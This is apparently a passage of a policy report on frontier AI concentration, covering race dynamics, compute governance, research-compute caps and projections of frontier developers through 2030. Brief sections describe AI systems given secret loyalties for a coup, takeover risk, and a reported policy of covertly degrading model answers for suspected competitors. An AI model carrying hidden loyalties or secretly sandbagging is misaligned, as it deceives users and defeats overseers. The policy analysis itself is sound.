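That goes too far, because a refusal matters less the further behind the refuser is. Suppose the others lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *f* of their normal pace, while the refuser continues at full speed. The refuser catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With a four-month lead and half the normal pace, this takes eight months, and the leaders make four months' less progress than they would have at their normal pace. If they stopped completely, the refuser would catch up in four months, and they would lose the same amount of progress. Whether they slow down or stop, the leaders can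 therefore delay their progress by at most *L* months without being overtaken.

By this reckoning, Meta left the leader very little room to slow down in mid-October 2026, when Meta's best model was two points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Two weeks later it left more room, as its best model was at least eight points behind on the revised index. Chinese developers left several months. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind in most 2026 measurements. Leads of this size allow a useful delay, but probably not one of two years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and concludes that an international agreement is likely to be necessary.

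The calculation assumes that followers can keep their pace without a leader to copy, which is doubtful. If the leaders slowed, followers might slow too, especially as they got closer to the front. Meta has its own data centres and research staff, so it would depend on the leaders less than most Chinese developers do.

### The models and the record

Some of what happened fits the models, in which a lead leaves room for caution and falling behind encourages risk. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead and called for a slower pace, while Meta was catching up and refused. SpaceXAI fits badly because Elon Musk supported a slowdown even though the company was behind. The company also earns a great deal by renting computing power to Anthropic, a factor the models leave out.

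The 2013 model explains Anthropic's delay less well. In late October the company led OpenAI by a single point on the revised index, and in the model a leader with so small an advantage would take almost no precautions. Either Anthropic cares less about losing than the teams in the model do, or the delay set it back so little that even a company in a close race could accept it. The estimate of two to three days favours the second explanation, though the first could also be true.

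The model also treats skill as fixed, while real developers compete to improve it. Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, and that this works best when Anthropic is ahead. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race on safety, and considers Anthropic's standards far from adequate. Gaining the lead that lets a developer be cautious may therefore speed up the field more than that caution later slows it down.

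On Raschka's index, frontier capability has risen faster since the start of September than it did over the summer. This doesn't show the pledges failed, because developers had probably begun work on most of those models before September, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been without them.

The episode is especially weak evidence about the effect of the number of developers. It involved one group of companies over less than three months, after one frightening incident, with no larger field facing the same incident for comparison. It does show that a few rivals can quickly agree to say they should slow down. A much better test would be whether a developer keeps waiting after a rival has overtaken it.

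## Whether concentration helps governments regulate frontier AI

Meta could refuse to slow down in September 2026 because the other developers had no power over it, though a government might have had. Many writers on AI policy think that governments can control frontier AI more easily when few companies develop it, which would be an important point in favour of a concentrated industry. The argument is stronger for concentration in the chip supply than for concentration among the companies that train models.

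### The argument for leverage

The best-known argument that concentration helps governments regulate frontier AI comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and only compute is physical. Large training runs use thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Regulators can count chips and the hours they run. A few companies control the key steps in making the chips. Governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, steer chips towards beneficial projects, and stop reckless ones.

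The concentration in that argument is among chip suppliers. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying agreements about AI, also counted it as helpful that only a small number of companies have the compute for frontier development. Together, the two ideas give an argument with five premises:

1. Only a few developers can train frontier models.
2. Governments can find out who they are and what they are training.
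3. The developers need inputs that governments can deny them.
4. They operate where a willing government can reach them.
5. Followers arrive late enough for society to prepare.

If training became cheap enough for fifty companies to reach the frontier, nearly all of them would still need chips from TSMC. A government would therefore keep its leverage over hardware, although it would need more staff to monitor fifty companies than five.

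### How the premises hold up in 2026

Few developers are at the very top. Epoch AI's list of the largest users of compute for frontier development has five names, and six firms signed the White House accord in September. Rules that also covered models up to a year behind the best would have to reach many more developers, since 16 already met that cut-off in November 2024.

Finding the companies is easier than finding out what they train. Epoch AI could measure Huawei's Horinger data centre partly from satellite images. But people who track compute learned only in December 2026, from Anthropic, that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Smaller runs are also easier to hide. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for 29 days, and those chips would make up less than a thousandth of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025.

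American export controls have kept Huawei's output of computing power far below Nvidia's, which shows that governments can deny developers chips. Yet the estimates for Horinger suggest that even a severe chip shortage may not prevent one frontier-sized training run.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, assumed that countries could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN points out that if frontier models need less compute than expected, more clusters are large enough. Nesov replies that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. But at the sixfold annual efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues measured, matching it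 would take less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP a year later.

The premise about jurisdiction holds well for the United States but poorly for other countries. The five largest compute users are all American, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. A European government can set conditions for selling a model in its market, but it cannot halt a training run in the United States. The US government has little control over Chinese developers except through chips, though it might slow them indirectly by slowing its own. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) points out that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker methods to steal.

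The fifth premise, about time, is the weakest. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only months. Legislatures can rarely pass a law that quickly, although a software company can fix many flaws in that time. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force more than three years later, in August 2024.

### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds let a government regulate only the largest training runs. A university that trains a small model has nothing to report, and a developer can work out before training whether the rules will apply. This early warning is useful because lawmakers cannot list all the dangerous capabilities of future models in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that more capable models are likely to have some that nobody has seen in existing ones.

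The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same figure. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the Commission has limited staff, so in practice the FLOP count is likely to decide which models officials examine.

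No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when the American order appeared, but three years later models trained with less compute than that were setting performance records. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that relying on 10^26 alone had meant the rules did not cover July's Hugging Face incident, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers.

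McCandlish thinks the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But the extra burden may be smaller than this suggests. If Nesov is right that Mythos and Fable took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, SB 53 already covers Anthropic, and a lower threshold would add to the paperwork it already has to do.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would also help for only a limited time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 15 months. The same drop would take about two years if compute needs fell threefold a year, and one year if they fell tenfold. Some followers' models are below even the lower threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 was when it roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million at $2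 a chip-hour, so without Anthropic's restriction to large developers, the rules would cover many mid-sized companies.

### Thresholds based on capability or company size

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over a FLOP count because it falls when methods improve, even if compute stays the same.

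But loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare.

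Regulators could instead test what finished models can do, which is closest to what they care about. But they can only test a model after the developer has trained it, and by then the developer's staff may already be using it.

Company size is easier to establish. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would not apply to a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell. A threshold based on research spending would cover it. Even a $1 billion threshold would be far below the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

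| What triggers the rules | When a regulator can know | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient and distilled models |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Tested capability | After training | Abilities that the tests do not bring out |
| Revenue | Once a year | Rich start-ups without sales |
| Research spending | Once a year | Cheap followers |

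Research spending seems the best basis for deciding which companies to watch, because the main barrier to the frontier is now a research programme costing billions of dollars a year. A rule based on spending would not cover a follower like Z.ai, which spends far less. But Z.ai is Chinese, so an American regulator could not have supervised its training under any of these rules.

### Capping the compute used for research

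Once governments have identified the companies, they still have to decide what to require of them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that politicians and developers talk about pacing AI when nobody knows what it would mean in practice. The most concrete proposal so far is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project.

Each company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It would convert the different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety. The company would then publish the share of computing power used for each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean would also have the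 company describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. They want companies to be legally liable for false reports, for example by making the figures part of their financial disclosures.

Once outsiders could trust these figures, a cap would move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In a hypothetical example, the share of compute that contributes to capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. OpenAI already used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, so a cap would move a smaller share of its chips than in the example.

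Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is about three times the delay Gould and Bostock estimate from a 60-day wait before using new models in research. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable agreement in place.

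The disclosures may be more important than the cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by breaking it on chips that nobody monitors. Even enforcing a rule against using new models internally would depend on knowing what all the chips were doing. Anthropic has published some figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

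Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, which could use outside computers or label capabilities research as safety work. They think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six points of a company's compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, or two-fifths more.

Having few frontier developers makes the auditor's work easier. If each company produced 30 project descriptions every two weeks, five companies would produce 3,900 a year. The 47 developers in the OECD's count would produce more than 36,000, and an auditor would have to understand 47 sets of logs. But the five largest users had at most about half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so the auditor would also need some assurance that a capped company, or a newcomer, was not renting part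 of the rest.

A cap on American companies alone might still leave them ahead of China. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and uses 15% for capabilities research, while China has one unit and uses 66%. The United States would then use 1.35 units and China 0.66. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Five equal American companies would have 0.27 units each, less than half of the Chinese pool. A country can therefore lead without any single one of its companies leading, though these figures crudely treat all of each country's AI compute as available to frontier developers.

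Other proposals differ on what to restrict. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap, which slows research immediately, with a required delay before developers use new models for research, which has better long-term effects. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that moves compute to safety research from serving customers instead of from capabilities research. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, making this shift early lowers it to 51% without delaying new capabilities. Gan assumed the 75%, so the result is weak evidence about the actual danger, but it suggests that developers could do more safety work without slowing progress.

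### Whether a plateau would dissolve the leverage

Governments would find frontier AI harder to regulate if many more companies could reach the frontier. Caputo argued in 2025 that this might happen if pretraining stopped producing better models. Leading companies would then reach a limit, which Caputo calls the pretraining frontier, and followers would catch up. The leaders would need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips would become cheaper and more companies could afford to reach the same limit. Researchers would leave to found their own companies, and investors would spread their money over many uncertain projects instead of backing one large one.

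Regulators would have more companies to watch and less idea where the next advance would come from. Caputo suggests that they could follow the main lines of research instead of every company, since there will probably be fewer lines of research than companies. However, the leaders would keep their advantage if developers found another use for large amounts of compute, such as letting models reason for longer.

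OpenAI has since published a record that allows a partial test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity is a form of pretraining loss, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

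So pretraining had not hit a lasting ceiling. Raschka (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. But the sudden improvement may be less remarkable than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small.

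The years of little progress in pretraining are a better test of Caputo's argument than the recent improvement. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Other developers caught up with OpenAI in that period, so the frontier did become more crowded.

But the rest of the predicted sequence did not follow. Chips did not become plentiful, because developers found other uses for them, and the price of renting them later rose. Capability also kept rising. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Caputo had allowed for this exception. The flat period weakened rules tied to pretraining but left governments' leverage over chips largely intact.

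The improvement since February 2026 does not necessarily restore the old rules. Two capability indexes show no matching break in their trends, and METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Raschka would like to see OpenAI's results plotted against training FLOP, a chart that should also interest regulators. If the gains came from larger runs, regulators can watch for such runs, but if they came from better methods, FLOP counts will become less informative each year.

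### What governments risk by relying on a few companies

Having only a few frontier developers makes them easier to supervise, but it also makes it easier for them to lobby together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups. In September, the four biggest AI developers agreed on a public position within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI also have enough revenue to pay for as much lobbying as they find useful.

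Some regulation could make the industry more concentrated. A regulator that finds a small number of companies easier to supervise has a reason not to welcome new ones. Caputo warns that if governments try to preserve bottlenecks in AI development, they may shut out competitors and let established companies shape the rules in their own favor.

Governments may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. If hospitals, ministries and the armed forces all ran on two or three models, a regulator's threat to withdraw one would not be very credible. Regulators need developers' help even to learn about the risks, because they can test an unreleased model only with its developer's permission. In early 2025 Caputo described the American AI Safety Institute as working mostly in partnership with frontier companies.

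Private companies also make their own rules. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski criticizes the company for thinking the decision was its to make.

The most serious danger is that a few people could use AI to seize political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state or company leader, or someone might secretly build such loyalty into them during training. A small group might also have sole access to capabilities that help with a coup,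 such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

Concentration matters most when only one developer has access to the most capable models. If five developers have similar models, each can help defend against misuse of the others' models, but nobody can do this if one developer is far ahead. In late 2026 the top two developers were one point apart on Artificial Analysis's revised index, so no company seems to have had such a lead. Released models don't fully show who is ahead, though, because developers can keep stronger ones to themselves or restrict them to a few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

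Government control is not an obvious remedy for the risk of a coup, because a head of state is among those who might attempt one. A government with power over every frontier developer could demand AI systems loyal to its leader, using the same leverage that would let a responsible government slow a dangerous project.

### Few developers under oversight, or many

People who prefer few developers reply that good rules can limit these dangers. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, protect privacy, attach procedural safeguards to every control and review the controls regularly. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, so that no company or government could start one alone. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that governing compute could itself create new risks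 for society.

Konwinski thinks it is a mistake to rely on concentration for safety. Medicine and aviation became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, but only employees of a few companies can now do that at the AI frontier. Konwinski also points to the early internet, where open protocols let anyone build new services without asking a telephone company. That comparison is less encouraging than it seems, because a few companies came to dominate the search and social media services built on those protocols.

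More developers would reduce the risk that any one of them gains too much power, but they would make a slowdown harder to arrange and verify. There is a good case for having few developers if the main danger is an accident or an attack with a powerful model, and for having many if the main danger is abuse of power by the people in charge.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because much of what each wants depends on who can inspect the companies and who can stop them. Five developers that answer to courts, legislators and independent auditors are safer in both respects than five that answer to one official. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent institutions, which does not require more companies to train frontier models.

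Outside checks on AI companies work only if the companies cannot remove them. Anthropic is letting in outside evaluators voluntarily, so it could ask them to leave unless a law guaranteed their access.

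## Projections of how many developers can afford frontier training by 2030

How many companies governments will have to inspect in 2030 depends on whether budgets keep up with training costs. Forecasts exist for the cost of future training runs and for the number of large models, but forecasts of the number of developers are hard to find. When Epoch AI projected the number of models in 2025, it listed a forecast of developers as work still to do. A simple version takes four steps:

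1. Project what a frontier training run will cost.
2. List the organisations that might pay for one, and estimate their budgets.
3. Decide what share of its budget an organisation would put into a single run.
4. Count the organisations for which that share covers the cost.

### A worked count

At $2 a chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If that cost grows 2.4-fold a year, the long-run rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the equivalent run in 2030 will cost $140 million × 2.4⁴, or $4.6 billion. At 3.5-fold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues give for the period since 2020, it will cost $21 billion. The largest runs of 2026 may have cost closer to $1 billion, which would grow to $33 billion by 2030 at the lower rate or $150 billion at the higher one.

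*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the capital spending that four large technology companies expect for 2026. This report counts about half of that spending as the companies' budgets for their own frontier models, because Epoch AI thinks the AI labs inside Google and Meta use roughly half of their parents' chips. It applies the same rule to Tencent, Alibaba and SpaceX. These budget estimates are generous, since a year's capital spending buys chips that last several years.

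OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computers, so all their compute spending counts. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), but most of the capacity it rents from SpaceX arrived later. The table therefore uses only the cost of its SpaceX rentals, which should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. That is a yearly rate of $37 billion, not a total for 2026. The figure for SpaceX is a guess based on spreading the cost of its $74 billion of planned data centres over three years.

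The last assumption is that one training run uses at most 10% of the frontier budget. Serving users takes about half of OpenAI's compute and experiments take much of the rest, so a developer that trains two or three large models a year would have roughly a tenth of its compute for each.

| Organisation | Yearly spending, 2026 | Frontier budget | Most it would pay for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 billion | $11 billion |
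| Google | $200 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion | $70 billion | $7 billion |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Anthropic | $37 billion | $37 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Tencent | $30 billion | $15 billion | $1.5 billion |
| SpaceX | $25 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Alibaba | $18 billion | $9 billion | $0.9 billion |

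The number of developers that can afford frontier training in 2030 then depends on how much these budgets grow. They would grow fourfold at 41% a year, which is close to the growth Fitzgerald expects for 2027, when the four largest spenders could together reach a trillion dollars. They would grow eightfold if they kept up their recent growth of about 70% a year.

| Cost of a frontier run in 2030 | Budgets as in 2026 | Budgets four times as large | Budgets eight times as large |
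|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| $21 billion | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| $33 billion | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| $150 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. In the last column, the four largest companies would together spend about $6 trillion a year, roughly 5% of the world's current output. Private Chinese companies such as ByteDance do not publish comparable accounts, so the list may omit one or two companies.

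The projection is also less reliable about which developers qualify than about how many. With a $21 billion run and budgets four times as large, the four that qualify are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Amazon and Microsoft had no leading model in 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two strongest developers, do not qualify. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A $21 billion run would therefore take 16% of its cash. The method measures who could pay from a normal year's budget and does not predict who would choose to.

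### Why the count cannot fall to zero

A frontier run costs whatever the best-funded developer decides to spend on it, so if nobody can pay $150 billion in 2030, the largest run that year will cost less. The zeros in the table therefore mean that the cost and budget projections are inconsistent with each other. They aren't evidence that frontier development would stop.

This suggests it is better to count the organisations that can spend a given fraction of what the richest can. On the 2026 figures, four have at least half of Amazon's frontier budget, six have at least a third, and eight have at least a tenth. These counts stay the same however fast costs rise, provided all the budgets grow at the same rate. By the lag formula near the start, a developer that spends a tenth of what the leaders spend trails them by about a year, so roughly eight could stay within a year of the frontier if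 money were the only constraint.

Budgets will not all grow at the same rate. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's was probably growing faster, while the combined spending of the four big technology companies grew 84% in the year to the third quarter. If these rates continue for just two years, OpenAI and Anthropic will overtake several of the companies above them in the table. The other developers' budgets could also all fall below a tenth of the leader's, though the 2026 figures show no sign of this yet.

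### Epoch AI's projection of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the price of the largest computing cluster. Multiplying the price by the computing speed that a dollar buys, and by the length of a run, gives the size of the largest run. In the median scenario, the cluster costs $200 billion in 2030. An H100 with its share of the server and network cost roughly $36,000 in 2023 and delivered about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. If performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, then by 2030:

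$200 billion × 7 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

for a run of 100 days. Epoch AI then assumes that other models spread out below the largest one much as they have since 2010, and draws each year's models at random from that distribution.

| Scenario for 2030 | Largest cluster | Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
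|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

The third column matters most here because it counts models near the frontier of their own time. The last column mainly shows that 10^26 FLOP will be an ordinary amount of training compute by 2030. The third column counts models rather than developers, but if each developer trained two such models a year, the median scenario would have five or six developers near the frontier, close to the worked count.

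The median of 11 has weak support. It extrapolates from 11% annual growth in the number of near-frontier models since 2010, but Epoch AI concedes that this trend is so weak that 3, the historical median, would also be a reasonable prediction for any year. Training all the models in the aggressive scenario would take about 700 gigawatts of power, but Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have only around 100 gigawatts in 2030.

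Epoch AI set the inputs for each scenario by hand, and all three pair higher investment with more models near the frontier. The conservative scenario therefore combines cheap frontier training with very few developers, because investors have lost interest and only one or two companies keep spending. Cheap frontier training with many developers is equally easy to imagine, particularly if costs stopped rising because larger training runs no longer produced better models.

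The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP may so far be below the median projection, which was about 30 by the start of 2027. Most 2026 Claude models were below that threshold, but few other developers have published the figures needed to check this.

### The July 2026 scenario study

In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Matsuoka (2026) projects that a frontier training run will cost $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if the present shortage of memory chips lasts that long. Matsuoka expects copying the previous frontier's "good enough" capability to cost about $5 million. Under this projection, frontier models would become luxury goods sold to the minority of customers who need them, while cheap open models would handle routine work.

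The arithmetic is short. Matsuoka assumes that a frontier run costs $1.5 billion in 2026, that developers increase its compute 2.5-fold a year, and that compute gets 25% cheaper each year, or 10% cheaper in a shortage:

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.75)⁴ ≈ $18 billion

$1.5 billion × (2.5 × 0.90)⁴ ≈ $38 billion

Costs therefore grow only 1.9-fold or 2.25-fold a year, slower than either rate in the worked count. The result is high because it starts from $1.5 billion. From $140 million, the same growth leads to $1.7 billion or $3.6 billion. Matsuoka gives no derivation for the $1.5 billion, which is plausible for the largest runs of 2026 but about ten times too high for a typical Claude model.

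The $5 million figure is based on a cost of $40 million in 2026, falling 40% a year. It covers further training and distillation on top of an open-weight model, but not the cost of training that original model. If Meta and the Chinese developers stopped releasing their weights, the cost of a "good enough" model would rise sharply. This cost falls much more slowly than the cost of a fixed capability, presumably because the target is the previous frontier, which will be far more capable in 2030 than in 2026.

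Matsuoka estimates that a newcomer buying hardware in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to move a given amount of data through memory, the main cost of generating text, as an established company running chips it has already written off. He expects the ratio to fall to 1.9 in 2027, then rise to between three and four by 2030 as established companies write off newer chips. A newcomer can avoid some of the extra cost by renting older chips, but their owner decides how much of the saving to pass on.

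The study's five scenarios deserve less weight than its cost model because their probabilities are personal judgements. Matsuoka gives a 25% chance to a crash in which a leading developer merges or has to refinance, and another 25% to a world where a few owners of older chips set prices. The estimate for a crash went from 15% to 30% and then to 25% over five drafts. Matsuoka also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped build the models and write the drafts, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT reviewed them. Both companies are among those studied.

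### Putting the projections on one scale

Epoch AI's figures are the cost of buying a cluster, while the others are the cost of a single training run. The two can be compared by counting only the share of the chips' value that a run uses up, which is about 7% for a 100-day run on chips that last four years.

| Projection | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative | $2 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP run, growing 2.4-fold a year | $4.6 billion |
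| Epoch AI, median | $14 billion |
| Matsuoka, base case | $18 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP run, growing 3.5-fold a year | $21 billion |
| Matsuoka, memory shortage | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | $68 billion |

Most of these projections fall between $4 billion and $40 billion. They are not independent, since nearly all extend the same few trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, likewise projects runs of 10^29 FLOP, a cost of billions of dollars per model and growth of two- to threefold a year. The $150 billion run is far above this range, and no budget in the worked count could cover it.

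### States and pooled projects

Some governments have AI budgets as large as a frontier developer's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. That is nearly $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Under the rules of the worked count, the UAE could pay about $3 billion for one training run, which would place it between Anthropic and Tencent. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans 2,200 megawatts of data centres, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

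The European Union is the main candidate for a pooled project. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. If the chips were H100s, one site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, so Europe could train a model the size of a typical 2026 Claude. At today's rental prices, a $4.6 billion run in 2030 would take a single site more than two and a half years. Five sites working together would need about six months, and a $21 billion run would take them over two years.

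Pooling would therefore make a frontier run possible, but only if the members agreed to train one model instead of five and could make distant sites work together, which SpaceX found hard. That run would also use all the chips, leaving none for experiments. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. They are right that other states remain dependent. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips, and about 70% of the national AI projects in an index they cite have a foreign partner, usually an American one. But a dependent state can still train a frontier model, just as Anthropic does on other companies' chips. The UAE therefore belongs in a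 count of who can pay for frontier training, even though it can't train without American permission.

Governments have a reason to attempt frontier training even if they expect no profit. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone, and foreign customers did not get Fable back until 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the US's ability to deny others the GPS signal was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

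A satellite system stays useful for many years, though, while a frontier model may fall behind within months, so a government would have to keep paying for new models. Governments and universities also have a shrinking share of computing power to build on. Private companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Most states will settle for something cheaper than frontier training. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model on H100s for $8 million to $14 million. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without an AI industry run open-weight models on their own computers, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Either option would give a government more control over the AI it uses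 without adding to the number of frontier developers.

### What would change the count most

Taking a $21 billion run and budgets four times as large as the starting point, one change at a time gives these results:

| Change | Organisations that can pay |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Costs grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold | 8 |
| One run may take 25% of the budget | 6 |
| One run may take only 5% | 1 |
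| Anthropic pays from its savings | 5 |
| Amazon and Microsoft leave training to others | 2 |
| Run costs $18 billion (Matsuoka's base case) | 5 |
| Run costs $38 billion (memory shortage) | 2 |

The number of developers that can afford frontier training depends heavily on how fast costs grow, and there are good reasons to expect that growth to slow. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples each year while the world's only triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For that supply to quadruple every year, capital spending would have to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

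Slower growth at the top would normally let others catch up, but if two developers already held 80% of the chips, a newcomer with enough money might still find none to rent. Power could also limit newcomers, since on current trends the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, nearly five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

Investors could force a slowdown sooner. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, had the worst trading day in its history after its results, losing $500 billion of market value even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slow growth in its search business was part of the reason. A company with large profits can carry on after such a loss, but one that depends on new funding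 may not be able to.

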